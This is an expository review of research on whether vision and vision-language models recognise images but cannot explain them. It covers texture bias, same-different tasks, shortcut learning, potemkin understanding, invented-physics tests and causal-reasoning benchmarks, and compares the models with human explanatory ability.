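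The full experiment used 1,280 such pictures, covering 16 categories. The researchers made them only from images that all four networks they tested had classified correctly. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then chose a category, after being told that there was no right or wrong answer. When their choice matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50 and ranged from 17% to 43% for the other three networks.

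The networks had learned to rely on texture because texture alone is nearly enough to label ImageNet pictures. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's overall shape, still had the correct label among its top five for 70% of the pictures. The researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When they trained and tested the patch network on these pictures, its top five included the correct label only 10% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures learned to use shape. On the original test, 81% of its answers that matched either the shape or the texture matched the shape.

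The same network design learned to rely on outline instead of texture when the training pictures changed, so the preference for texture was not a fixed limit of the design. Relying on outline makes the network's recognition more like a person's, but it doesn't supply an explanation, because a network can recognise elephants by their outline without representing anything about why they have trunks.

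### An elephant in a living room

An *object detector* draws a box around each object it finds in a picture and labels it. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at various places in a photograph of a living room. A leading detector sometimes missed the elephant and sometimes labelled it a chair. Depending on where the elephant was, the detector also missed a cup or a book it had found before, or relabelled a chair as a couch. Some of these objects did not overlap with the elephant.

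To find out how often this happened, the researchers moved pasted objects across 29 pictures in steps of five pixels. At each position they matched the detector's original boxes with new ones that had the same label, and measured how much they overlapped. They counted the detections as disturbed if the average overlap was below one half. By this fairly loose standard, the pasted object disturbed the other detections at 20.6% of positions. The figure was 4.5% at positions where the pasted object covered none of the other objects. Much of the disturbance therefore came from one object hiding another, which is less strange than the living-room example suggests.

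In the remaining cases, the affected objects were still in full view, so the errors are harder to excuse. One cause may be interference between features from different objects. A detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra, even when the researchers blacked out everything outside the cat's bounding box. When they also blacked out everything in the box except the cat, the label became "cat". Adding random noise outside the box changed the label to "dog". The label therefore depended on pixels that were not part of the cat.

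Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledged that pasting creates unnatural edges, and that the detector may never have seen an elephant among books. However, similar errors occurred when they copied an object to another part of the same picture, so unusual combinations of objects can't fully explain the errors.

Tsotsos suggested to Quanta Magazine that the deeper problem was the one-way flow of information through these networks. People who find a scene confusing look again, knowing what to look for, while the network produces its answer after a single pass. He had already developed a theory of how human vision takes this second look, so the results suited his view, but the experiment did not compare networks with and without one.

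### Same or different

Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) also suspected that one-way networks were missing something. In *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, they tested whether networks could classify two shapes as the same or different. The answer depends on how the shapes compare, so no feature of either shape alone can reveal it.

Researchers trained nine small convolutional networks on 23 problems with simple outline shapes. The networks learned many of the problems about position, such as whether the largest of three shapes lay between the other two, but did worse on those about whether shapes were the same. On the hardest, the best network did not do significantly better than chance after a million examples, whereas people in an earlier study had learned from about six.

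In a second experiment, Ricci and colleagues used the same pictures for both kinds of problem. Each picture contained small square patterns, and the network had to learn either how they were arranged or whether any two were identical. It always learned the arrangement quickly. It judged sameness less accurately when the researchers enlarged the whole picture, which let the patterns lie farther apart. Once the image size exceeded 60 pixels, more than half of the training runs never got above chance. Adding more patterns also lowered accuracy. Enlarging the patterns made no significant difference here, although Quanta Magazine's *Same or Different?* reports that making the shapes larger reduced accuracy.

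Ricci and colleagues proposed that the network learns filters that subtract one region of the picture from another. Such a filter works for any pair of patterns, but only in one arrangement. A larger picture allows many more arrangements. On this account, the network learns a collection of solutions for particular arrangements but never the general rule. They argued that the feedback connections found in biological vision might be needed to learn the rule.

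Later results count against that suggestion. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used a ResNet-50 pretrained to classify ImageNet images. The network, which has no feedback connections, reached high accuracy on all 23 problems with 28,000 training images for each. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* describes similar networks that exceeded 95% accuracy on four of the hard problems, although they needed 400,000 images.

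Good accuracy on one style of drawing doesn't show that a network has learned the general rule. Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers found that changing an outline's thickness from one pixel to two often cut accuracy from near perfect to barely above chance. Puebla told Quanta Magazine that convolutional networks were very unlikely to solve the problem by themselves.

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, had more success with a vision transformer, a network that can relate any part of a picture to any other. It first learned to match images with captions. After further training on pairs of squiggles, it correctly judged whether the two items were the same in 97.7% of pictures of handwritten characters, 99.1% of those with coloured shapes and 96.7% of those with photographed objects. These are typical scores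 from five runs, one of which did substantially worse.

The training pictures mattered a great deal. The same network, trained on photographs of objects, scored 50% on squiggles, which is chance. It had probably learned to compare colours and textures, which the squiggles lacked.

Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, returned to the small networks of 2018 and changed only the training procedure. They treated each kind of shape as a separate task t, with its own loss L_t. Ordinary training looks for one set of connection strengths φ that makes the total loss small:

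Σ_t L_t(φ)

*Meta-learning* looks for starting strengths θ that give a small loss after brief practice on each task:

Σ_t L_t(θ − α∇L_t(θ))

The subtracted term is the adjustment made during practice, and α sets its size. A starting point that suits only one kind of shape does badly on the others, so the procedure favours whatever the tasks have in common.

With ordinary training on ten kinds of shape, the networks mostly stayed at chance. With meta-learning on the same images, a network with six convolutional layers got nearly everything right. The researchers then left one kind of shape at a time out of training and tested the network on it. Accuracy was around 95% or higher except on arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. It was lowest on lines, but still above chance. Puebla's forecast therefore looks too pessimistic, at least for most of these shapes. People who took the failures of 2018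 as limits on all such networks were wrong, because those failures showed what particular networks had learned from particular training.

### Shortcuts in pretrained vision models

Developers often train a small classifier on the output of a large network that has already been trained on a huge collection of images. Any shortcut in the large network can affect every classifier built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in several pretrained networks in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025).

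Researchers built a classifier from PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, which learns by matching images with their captions. The classifier detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with an accuracy of 88.6%. It made no mistakes on images from a large older archive, all of which were negative. On a more varied collection, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negative cases (40%). With so few cases, the true rate could be quite different.

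To find the cause, they took pairs of X-rays that PubMedCLIP represented as similar and traced the similarity score back through the model's layers to divide it among pairs of regions, one from each image. In their examples of COVID-19 patients, much of the similarity came from writing on the X-rays.

CLIP also relied on text in pictures. A classifier built on it identified eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the researchers added a logo to every picture. When they removed the parts of an early layer that responded most strongly to text, accuracy on the pictures with logos rose to 85.0%. Two other pretrained networks responded to people in photographs of fish. One network's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6%, and the other's from 83.1% to 75.6%, on a rebalanced set in which every picture contained a person.

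These drops are fairly small, so the classifiers must also have used features that survived the changes. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the shortcuts more to the training method than to the data. CLIP learns to attend to text and faces because they help it match pictures to captions, even if they are irrelevant to a later task. In *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, describes PubMedCLIP's reliance on text as inherited from CLIP.

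Some vision-language models use CLIP as their visual encoder and could inherit the same fault. They can also rely on shortcuts in the wording of a question, which classifiers don't receive.

### From the wrong features to a missing explanation

A classifier can label a picture correctly using the wrong features. A network that detects umbrellas when it should detect clouds, for example, has not identified what needs explaining. The critics are right that high accuracy on ordinary test pictures is poor evidence that a network uses the right features or is capable of explanatory reasoning.

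But the experiments do not test explanation itself. A classifier cannot answer a why-question, so its failure to answer one is not evidence about what it represents. Suppose a classifier labels skies correctly however researchers change the street below. It might contain some representation of how droplets affect light, or only a good detector of grey, and its labels would be the same in either case. Similarly, a network that labels a cat with elephant skin as an elephant may still represent the cat's outline in its inner layers but give it too little weight to determine the label.

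Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty by asking a vision-language model what will happen next in a scene. Some models describe the scene correctly but predict poorly what follows.

### Are the comparisons with people fair?

People and animals take shortcuts too. In their 2020 article, Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by seeing subtle differences in colour, until researchers discovered that they were smelling the paint. They also imagine a student, Bob, who memorises a history chapter and does better in a multiple-choice exam than Alice, who has tried to understand it. Bob's mark doesn't show that he understands history, though he may still be capable of understanding it. Similarly, a network's use of a shortcut is weak evidence about what the network could learn.

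People and networks still differ despite this objection. People recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but unusual surroundings affect their answers much less than those of networks. In the texture experiment, people and networks gave very different answers about the same pictures.

Other comparisons have been less fair. People come to a same-or-different task after a lifetime of seeing, so comparing their six examples with an untrained network's million is misleading. Funke and colleagues found a similar problem in research on the smallest recognisable piece of a picture. Earlier researchers had cropped or blurred photographs until most people could no longer identify the object. Around that point, a tiny reduction lowered people's accuracy by 0.71 but computer vision systems' accuracy by only 0.14. These earlier researchers concluded that the systems lacked features critical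 to human recognition.

The original search used crops chosen to suit people. When Funke and colleagues repeated it with crops chosen to suit a network, the network's confidence in the correct label fell by 0.99. Both people and networks have a point at which recognition collapses, but they reach it with different crops.

Researchers can also be too quick to decide which shortcut a network has taken. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones, and it scored 99.95%, while people scored 88%. Its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed colour or thickness, so it had not learned the concept as people understand it. A second network, which could use only small patches of each image, got close to 90%, often by spotting the loose end of a short line. ResNet-50 must have relied mainly on something other than this plausible shortcut, because it still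 did well when the researchers added short distracting lines that made the patch network fail.

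## Asking for explanations in words and testing whether they can be applied

We can ask a network why-questions directly if it accepts questions as well as images. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) built a large early test of *visual question answering*, which means answering written questions about pictures. They asked online workers to write questions that anyone looking at the picture could answer but that would stump a "smart robot" able to name everything in it. Ten other workers answered each question, and a network's answer counted as fully correct if it exactly matched at least three of theirs.

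The networks in this study were still close to classifiers. One part turned the image into a list of numbers, another did the same for the question, and a softmax selected one of the 1,000 most frequent answers in the training data. They could output "blue" but could not compose a sentence about molecules. The task rarely required a sentence, since 89% of the workers' answers were a single word.

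The scores below come from a simple version of the network, which registered what words a question contained but little about their order.

| | "What color" questions | "Why" questions |
|---|---|---|
| Network, question only | 33.4% | 16.2% |
| Network, question and image | 43.5% | 13.9% |
| People, question only | 28.7% | 11.8% |
| People, question and image | 86.1% | 21.5% |

Giving the network the image raised its score on colour questions by ten points but slightly lowered its score on why-questions. The network was evidently answering why-questions from their wording. It did better than people who hadn't seen the image, probably because it had learned which answers were common.

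The network's low score on why-questions is weak evidence that it could recognise but not explain, because even people who saw the picture scored only 21.5% on those questions. People could presumably explain what they saw, but they phrased it in different ways, and the scoring required an exact match. The network also came closer to people on why-questions (65% of their score) than on colour questions (51%). The finding that the image didn't help is more informative.

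### What current models know

A current vision-language model gives the textbook explanation when asked why the sky in a photograph is blue. So the simplest version of the claim that networks recognise but cannot explain is false for these models.

These models' knowledge of science also goes well beyond famous questions, though physics was still a weak point in 2025. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.9% on PHYBench, a set of 500 original physics problems, while human experts scored 61.9%. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the best models scored above 90% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. People with doctorates in the relevant subject score between 65% and 74%.

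Humanity's Last Exam covers many more disciplines. Its makers, Phan and colleagues, reported a best score of 8% in early 2025. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports 53% for Claude Fable 5, the highest recorded by then, even though it refused to answer 9% of the questions.

Problems with diagrams are more relevant here. *SeePhys* (2025) collected 2,000 physics questions with images, and no frontier model of the time answered more than 55% correctly. Its successor, *SeePhys Pro* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tests whether the same problem becomes harder when its information moves from text into an image. It has four versions of each of 1,000 problems. The first is entirely in words. The second moves the structure of the system, such as the layout of a circuit, into a diagram, and the third adds the quantities and labels to that diagram. The fourth is a single image containing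 everything, with the question in handwriting.

The researchers gave the same 200 problems to some of the models and to 100 Chinese high-school students:

| | Words only | Structure in diagram | Quantities also in diagram | Everything in one image | Right on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.0% | 67.0% | 56.5% | 46.5% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0% | 72.0% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 47.0% |
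| Students | 54.0% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 56.0% | 49.0% |

The study tested 15 models on four versions of the problems, all with identical physics. Average accuracy fell from 49.2% on the first version to 35.8% on the last. The largest drop came when the quantities moved into the diagram, so the models often failed to read a value or attached it to the wrong object. On these problems, the models were better at reasoning from a description than at reading the picture, which is nearly the opposite of the usual complaint that neural networks recognise images correctly but lack explanatory reasoning.

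Xiang and colleagues took their problems from public datasets, textbooks and examination papers, and then rewrote them. A model might still solve the version in words partly because it resembles something in its training text, and lose that help when the words are removed. Neither a high score nor a fluent paragraph about the blue sky can rule this out.

### Explaining a concept and using it

The objection that models recall explanations without reasoning is a more practical form of the causal parrots argument. One test is to ask the model to apply its explanation to a case the explanation doesn't mention. Another is to change a premise, such as a law of physics, so that the memorised answer becomes wrong.

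*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) applies the first approach to questions about characters in short stories. Some questions are about what a character believes, feels or intends. Others require the model to use that mental state, for example to predict what the character will do. The paper defines the gap as the accuracy on the first kind minus the accuracy on the second. A gap near zero can mean that a model is good at both or bad at both, so the gap can't be interpreted without the two accuracies.

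*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of this kind. Its title refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. The study begins with a theory of why exams work for people. A concept such as the haiku has endless possible examples, but people misunderstand it in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and write faulty haikus too, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake.

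To state this precisely, let an *interpretation* f be a rule that sorts every relevant string of text into valid and invalid uses of the concept. Let f* be the correct interpretation, and F_h the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions S with this property:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly has understood the concept. A model may interpret the concept in a way that no person does, and it can then answer the keystone questions correctly but get other questions about the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*.

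They took definitions as their keystones and tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, the researchers asked it to judge whether examples fitted the concept, to produce an example under certain constraints, and to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The models got about 28% of the judgements wrong, along with 40% of the productions and 40% of the edits. (The paper prints 0.55 for the judgements because it doubles that rate, so that guessing would score 1.)

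In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme.

To measure this kind of inconsistency separately, the researchers had models write examples and non-examples of each concept and then judge them in a new session. Without the doubling, GPT-4o's judgments contradicted what it had written 32% of the time, and o3-mini's only 1.5%. OpenAI trained o3-mini to work through a problem before answering, so this inconsistency is probably not a permanent feature of language models.

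A critic on the forum LessWrong objects in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study had no human comparison group. The objection is serious because the theory depends on which mistakes people can make. Mancoridis and colleagues reply only that they found errors that no person who understood the concept would make, and give examples. The critic also objects to the doubled scores, but then halves the rates for producing and editing examples, which the researchers had not doubled.

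Some of the tasks measure more than understanding. One requires constructing a game with a three-by-three table of payoffs, in which every number is different and a specified number of outcomes are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no player can do better without another doing worse. Someone who understands Pareto optimality could still make a mistake while building the table. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every production task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 failed none on psychological biases, but each result is based on only about ten answers.

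The correct answers are also less certain in some subjects than in others. For the biases, they were set by a vote of three psychologists, who judged whether the writers of Reddit posts showed, for example, naive cynicism. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed from the majority's on 41% of those judgements, but only 9% of its answers were wrong in game theory, where the concepts have exact definitions. Some of its apparent misunderstandings of the biases may come from posts that can reasonably be judged either way.

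Even so, the rhyme example and the high failure rates on editing show that these models' correct definitions of a concept were a poor guide to how well they could use it. There is much less evidence that people differ from the models in this respect. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and all the tasks were in text.

More recent results don't consistently show that models state rules they can't use. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tested 16 vision-language models on learning a visual concept from one example and a few counterexamples. When given the rule, all but the smallest applied it almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.98. When the models had to work out the rule themselves, ten scored only between 0.46 and 0.69, even when written descriptions replaced the pictures. These rules concern visible attributes and are probably much easier to apply than Pareto optimality. The result still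 suggests that failure to apply a known rule is not a general limit of such models, which may have more trouble finding a rule that nobody has stated.

### Changing the laws of physics

Changing a question's premise can reveal when a model is relying on recall, because the memorised answer will now be wrong. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a scale from 0 to 3 for marking such answers. If the premise is that air scatters long wavelengths more strongly than short ones, the reverse of the real law, a model that briefly mentions this and then explains why the sky is blue scores 1. It scores 2 if it tries to use the new law but makes a significant mistake. To score 3, it must apply the law, conclude that the sky overhead would be reddish, and explain the reasoning without falling back on real physics.

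Zhang's tests are harder, because the model has to discover the altered law. In the simplest of three worlds, force produces speed instead of acceleration, so F = mv replaces Newton's F = ma. A block moves at full speed as soon as someone pulls it and stops the moment the pull ends. The model isn't given the equation. It reads twelve observations in everyday language and has to propose rules that explain them all, without using words such as "mass" or "acceleration". Three fresh sessions follow. In the first, the model rewrites its rules so that someone else could apply them. In the second, it predicts what will happen in new situations, and in the third, it reviews its own work.

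Zhang ran five trials each with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only 6 of the 15 trials passed, but the standard was strict. GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions in all five of its trials, but failed three because its list of rules was repetitive or badly organised. In 14 of the 15 trials, every prediction was correct for a world in which F = mv, even though Gemini had failed to state the rules properly in three of those 14.

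These predictions are the study's best evidence against pure recall. In this world, an object released from a moving hand drops straight down instead of following a curve as it would in real physics. None of the 45 numerical predictions used the ratio that F = ma would give.

The second world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster and a cart stops when nobody pushes it. Again 6 of the 15 trials passed. The models had probably encountered these ideas many times as examples of a mistaken theory, and modern physics kept leaking into their answers. Zhang again graded strictly. In one trial Claude wrote that it would not use the standard answer that a feather falls just like an iron ball, and Zhang counted this as a leak because it showed knowledge of the answer.

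No trial passed in the third world, where every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second for no further reason. A spring that starts out swinging 10 centimetres to each side swings 3.7 centimetres after 100 seconds, since 0.99 to the power of 100 is about 0.37. Of 60 numerical predictions, 37 were right, and the other 23 had the right direction but the wrong amount. Zhang found that the models' most common mistake was to treat energy as the quantity that decays. A spring's energy depends on the square of its swing, so if energy fell by 1% a second, the swing would still be about 6 centimetres after 100 seconds.

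No prediction had the wrong direction, but this is less impressive than Zhang suggests, because ordinary experience supplies the direction. Real springs, spinning tops and cups of tea also run down. The rule is also hard to apply consistently. The height a pendulum reaches is roughly proportional to the square of its swing angle, so the height and the angle can't both shrink by 1% a second. Some of the 23 errors may come from that ambiguity.

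The distinction between the direction of a difference and its amount still matters for explanations. Anyone might guess that the sky under a red giant is less blue than the Earth's, but finding its actual colour requires a calculation.

In DiscoverPhysics, Wiemann and colleagues let models experiment in 22 simulated worlds with unusual laws, such as forces that periodically reverse or invisible particles that pull on the visible ones. Over several rounds, a model places test particles and observes where they go. It then submits an explanation in words and a program that predicts the motion. The model passes if its predictions have a normalised error below 10% and another language model gives its explanation at least 0.9 out of 1 on a marking scheme written by people.

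Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds at the first attempt and 50% within five attempts, while GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% and 36.4%. The slightly earlier GPT-5.4 passed only 0.9% at the first attempt. Both leading models usually failed in worlds with something hidden, such as an extra dimension. Wiemann and colleagues think this was mainly because the models experimented too little.

GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but its explanations stopped improving after four rounds of experiments while its predictions kept getting better. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as settling on a formula early and then tuning it. Claude's explanations kept improving. The final explanation scores were 0.61 for Claude and 0.59 for GPT-5.5, each with a standard error of 0.03, so the study doesn't show that either model explains better overall.

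In the experiments with invented worlds, the models had to work out each world's laws from observations. This is strong evidence that frontier models can do more than repeat explanations from their training text. The experiments also show that this ability is unreliable, especially when the model must find the cause itself. Zhang presented the worlds as text, and Wiemann and colleagues presented theirs as measurements, so neither study shows that a model could do the same from a photograph.

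### How well people explain

In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, write out step by step how each one works, and then rate themselves again. People gave themselves lower ratings the second time. They had mistaken familiarity with a device for knowledge of how it works, an error Rozenblit and Keil called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Ratings dropped much less for plain facts, such as the capitals of countries, so the effect wasn't just general overconfidence.

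Surveys suggest that many adults lack the knowledge needed to explain the sky. Pew Research Center (2013) found that 20% of American adults could identify nitrogen as the main gas in the atmosphere. Pew Research Center (2015) later found that 35% knew that a sound wave's amplitude determines its loudness, while 33% chose its frequency. The center also reported that 46% could pick out which of four pictures showed how light passes through a magnifying glass, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

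National Geographic points out that some questions in such surveys are closer to trivia than to comprehension. The nitrogen question is open to this objection, because a person could understand scattering without knowing which gas does most of it. Another question from the 2015 report comes closer to testing an explanation. People had to compare the boiling point of water in Los Angeles, near sea level, with that in Denver, high in the mountains. Only 34% knew that it is lower in Denver.

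Almost every sighted adult can recognise a blue sky, but judging by these figures, most probably could not say why it is blue. Current vision-language models readily give the textbook explanation. "Recognises but cannot explain" therefore describes people at least as well as it describes these models, so it can't be what separates the two.

A better candidate is how consistently the abilities occur together. In SeePhys Pro, the students solved fewer problems stated in words than the leading models did, but they got about 91% of the ones they solved right in all four versions, compared with about 66% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 45% for Claude Opus 4.7. Memory may have helped the students if they saw several versions of the same problem, but they didn't find the physics harder when it was in a picture.

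People and models may also respond differently after explaining something badly. Rozenblit and Keil's participants lowered their ratings of their own understanding once they had tried to write an explanation. When Zhang's models reviewed their own earlier work, they reported no error in at least two-thirds of the trials that contained one. But lowering a general rating is easier than finding a particular mistake, and people also overlook their own errors.

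A correct explanation is weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person. Few people learn to talk fluently about Rayleigh scattering without learning some of the surrounding physics, although a student cramming for an exam might. A language model can learn the wording even if it can't use the idea in any other way.

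## Tests that score recognition and explanation on the same images

If researchers score recognition and explanation separately on the same images, they can tell whether a model that explains a picture badly lacks causal knowledge or has misread the picture. They can also tell whether a good explanation came from reasoning about causes or only required the model to recognise what was there.

Ordinary why-questions often don't separate explanation from recognition. Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR) is a collection of multiple-choice questions about pictures. One asks why a person is holding on to a rope, and the correct answer is that the person would otherwise be washed away. *What's Missing in Vision-Language Models?* (Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can reject one wrong answer because the picture contains no train tracks, and the other two because nobody is tying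 the rope to anything or climbing over the boat. The model can therefore choose the correct answer without working out what the rope is for. The researchers checked 100 of VCR's causal questions and found that recognising objects and activities was enough to answer 46 of them.

### Which event caused which

Weng and colleagues built two tests, VQA-Causal and VCR-Causal, in which a model chooses between two captions that contain the same objects and activities and differ only in which event caused which. They started with 1,947 why-questions from VQA, the early test by Agrawal and colleagues, and 3,511 from VCR, and used GPT-4-turbo to turn each question and its answers into pairs of captions. For a picture of a woman in the rain, the true caption is "The woman's holding an umbrella is caused by the rain" and the false one is "The rain is caused by the woman holding an umbrella". Every picture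 has twelve such pairs, each with a different connecting phrase, such as "because" or "lead to".

Nine of the networks in the study were image-text matching models such as CLIP, which score how well a caption matches an image. These models can't write explanations but can rank two of them, so a choice counted as correct if the true caption got the higher score.

To test recognition, the researchers gave the same 1,947 images four new captions each. Two were true, and two had a wrong object or activity. A model passed only if the true captions got the two highest scores, which would happen by chance one time in six. These are the results for four of the nine models:

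| | Objects and activities | Causal order |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP (large version) | 95.5% | 48.7% |
| NegCLIP | 87.6% | 50.9% |
| CLIP (smaller version) | 76.5% | 51.6% |
| FLAVA | 71.9% | 48.5% |
| Chance | 16.7% | 50.0% |

All nine models scored between 72% and 96% on objects and activities, but only between 49% and 52% on causal order, where people scored 99%. On VCR-Causal, the models scored between 48% and 54%, and people scored 98%.

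The models seem to recognise what is in the pictures, but the results for separate phrases show that they favoured captions with a particular order of cause and effect rather than guessing at the causes. Phrases such as "is caused by" put the effect first, while phrases such as "lead to" put the cause first. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP with extra training on word order, chose the true caption about 65% of the time with effect-first phrases and only 31% of the time with cause-first phrases. So it chose the caption that began with the effect about two-thirds of the time with both kinds of phrase. FLAVA tended to prefer captions that began with the cause. These preferences raised scores on some phrases and lowered them on others, so the averages were near 50%.

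If a network doesn't distinguish "is caused by" from "leads to", this test can't show whether it has learned that rain makes people use umbrellas. The recognition test was easier in this respect, because a model could reject a false caption by detecting one wrong word. A fairer control would reverse a relation that isn't causal, for example "the cup is on the book" and "the book is on the cup". Weng and colleagues cite earlier studies in which vision-language models also did poorly on spatial relations, so the difficulty may be with relations in general, not just causal ones.

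The false captions are also often absurd whatever the picture shows, since umbrellas never cause rain. People could probably have scored nearly as well without seeing the images. Weng and colleagues tried to rule out answering from the text alone by testing Vicuna, a language model that receives no image. It scored 51% on VQA-Causal, which they take as evidence that text alone isn't enough. However, a reader with ordinary general knowledge could reject most of the false captions, so the result is better evidence about Vicuna, a small model from 2023, than about whether the text is enough. On VCR-Causal, Vicuna scored 56%, while LLaVA 1.5, which did receive the images, scored 52%.

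The study tested no frontier models, only four vision-language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in a network). LLaVA 1.6 did best on VQA-Causal, with 58%. Qwen3-VL, a newer model, scored 42%, and only 25% when the connecting word was "cause". Guessing would score about 50%, so something systematic must have biased Qwen3-VL towards the false captions. The scoring may have contributed, because the researchers asked about each caption separately and, if the model answered "no" to both, compared the probabilities of the two "no" answers.

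Weng and colleagues attribute the failures to a scarcity of causal wording in training captions. They found such wording in only 4,026 of about 5.2 million captions (0.08%) sampled from LAION-400M, a large collection of images with captions, and in 53 of 415,795 captions (0.01%) in MSCOCO, another common collection. These counts leave out captions that imply a cause without stating it, such as "woman sheltering from the rain". Scarce causal wording is also a better explanation for the failures of the matching models than for those of vision-language models, which contain a language model trained on many causal statements in ordinary text.

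To test whether better data would help, the researchers trained NegCLIP further on 4,891 why-questions from VQA, each with true and reversed captions. Its score rose from 50.9% to 61.5% on VQA-Causal, and from 51.3% to 57.4% on VCR-Causal, which uses different images. On VQA-Causal, accuracy rose from 31% to 52% with cause-first phrases, but only from 65% to 68% with effect-first phrases. The training therefore worked mainly by weakening the model's preference for one word order. The model's accuracy at matching ordinary captions to MSCOCO images fell by only a few points.

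### Writing the causes as a chain

Vision-language models can write explanations, so researchers can test whether those explanations have any causal structure behind them. *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* (Hoang and Hasan, 2026) introduces CAGE, a test built from 5,500 everyday photographs. Each photograph has nine questions, three for each of Pearl's levels. For a picture of a beach, an association question is what colour the leftmost umbrella is. An intervention question is what would happen to the umbrellas if a strong wind blew from the mountains, and a counterfactual question is how the scene would have differed on a holiday weekend.

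The models first answered every question in prose. In a separate run, they had to write a causal chain before answering the intervention and counterfactual questions. For the wind, a suitable chain is "strong wind → force on umbrellas → umbrellas topple". The chain needed at least one arrow for an intervention question and at least two for a counterfactual question. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the responses for 500 of the photographs from 0 to 10.

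Hoang and Hasan summarise the results with the *Abstraction Gap*. If T is a model's average mark for prose in the run without chains, and C is its average mark for chains, then:

AG = (T − C) / T

For example, CogVLM2, a model with 19 billion parameters, averaged 8.11 for prose and 1.37 for chains on the counterfactual questions. Its gap was (8.11 − 1.37) / 8.11, or 0.83, so its chains scored 83% lower than its prose. A gap of zero means the two scores were equal, but a model that did badly at both tasks could also have a small gap.

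The main experiment covered eight older open models. Seven had an average gap of at least 0.50, and mPLUG-Owl2 had the largest, at 0.92. The eighth, LLaVA-NeXT, had almost none, at 0.035. Size didn't explain the differences, since InternVL2, with 76 billion parameters, had a gap of 0.57.

When they answered in prose, most of the models did about as well on causal questions as on recognition. CogVLM2 averaged 8.38 on the association questions, 8.26 on the interventions and 8.11 on the counterfactuals. LLaVA-CoT was the clear exception, scoring 7.92 on association but only 3.07 on interventions. For most of these models, CAGE found hardly any gap between recognising and explaining, though it did find one between two ways of writing an explanation.

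Hoang and Hasan conclude that fluent prose conceals a lack of structural understanding. Another possibility is that the models failed to follow an unfamiliar instruction about format. The researchers sorted the responses of four models by what went wrong, and the table sets this beside the marks on counterfactual questions:

| | Prose mark | Chain mark | Gap | Followed the format | Blank | Prose but no chain |
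|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 7.94 | 7.61 | 0.04 | 89.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 6.68 | 2.05 | 0.69 | 10.9% | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 6.92 | 1.32 | 0.81 | 9.0% | 76.4% | 11.4% |
| CogVLM2 | 8.11 | 1.37 | 0.83 | 1.6% | 16.7% | 81.3% |

The large gaps therefore come mostly from missing chains, not from chains with the causes in the wrong order. CogVLM2 usually wrote prose instead of the requested chain, while LLaVA-RLHF usually wrote nothing. Hoang and Hasan argue that a fault in the test would have produced blanks at similar rates in every model. But models differ in how well they follow unusual instructions, so a faulty test could also produce different rates.

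Two further experiments changed the instructions. In one, the models listed the steps with commas instead of arrows. In the other, they wrote the prose answer first and the chain afterwards. The gaps changed as follows:

| | Arrows, chain first | Commas | Arrows, prose first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.035 | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.501 | 0.400 | 0.144 |
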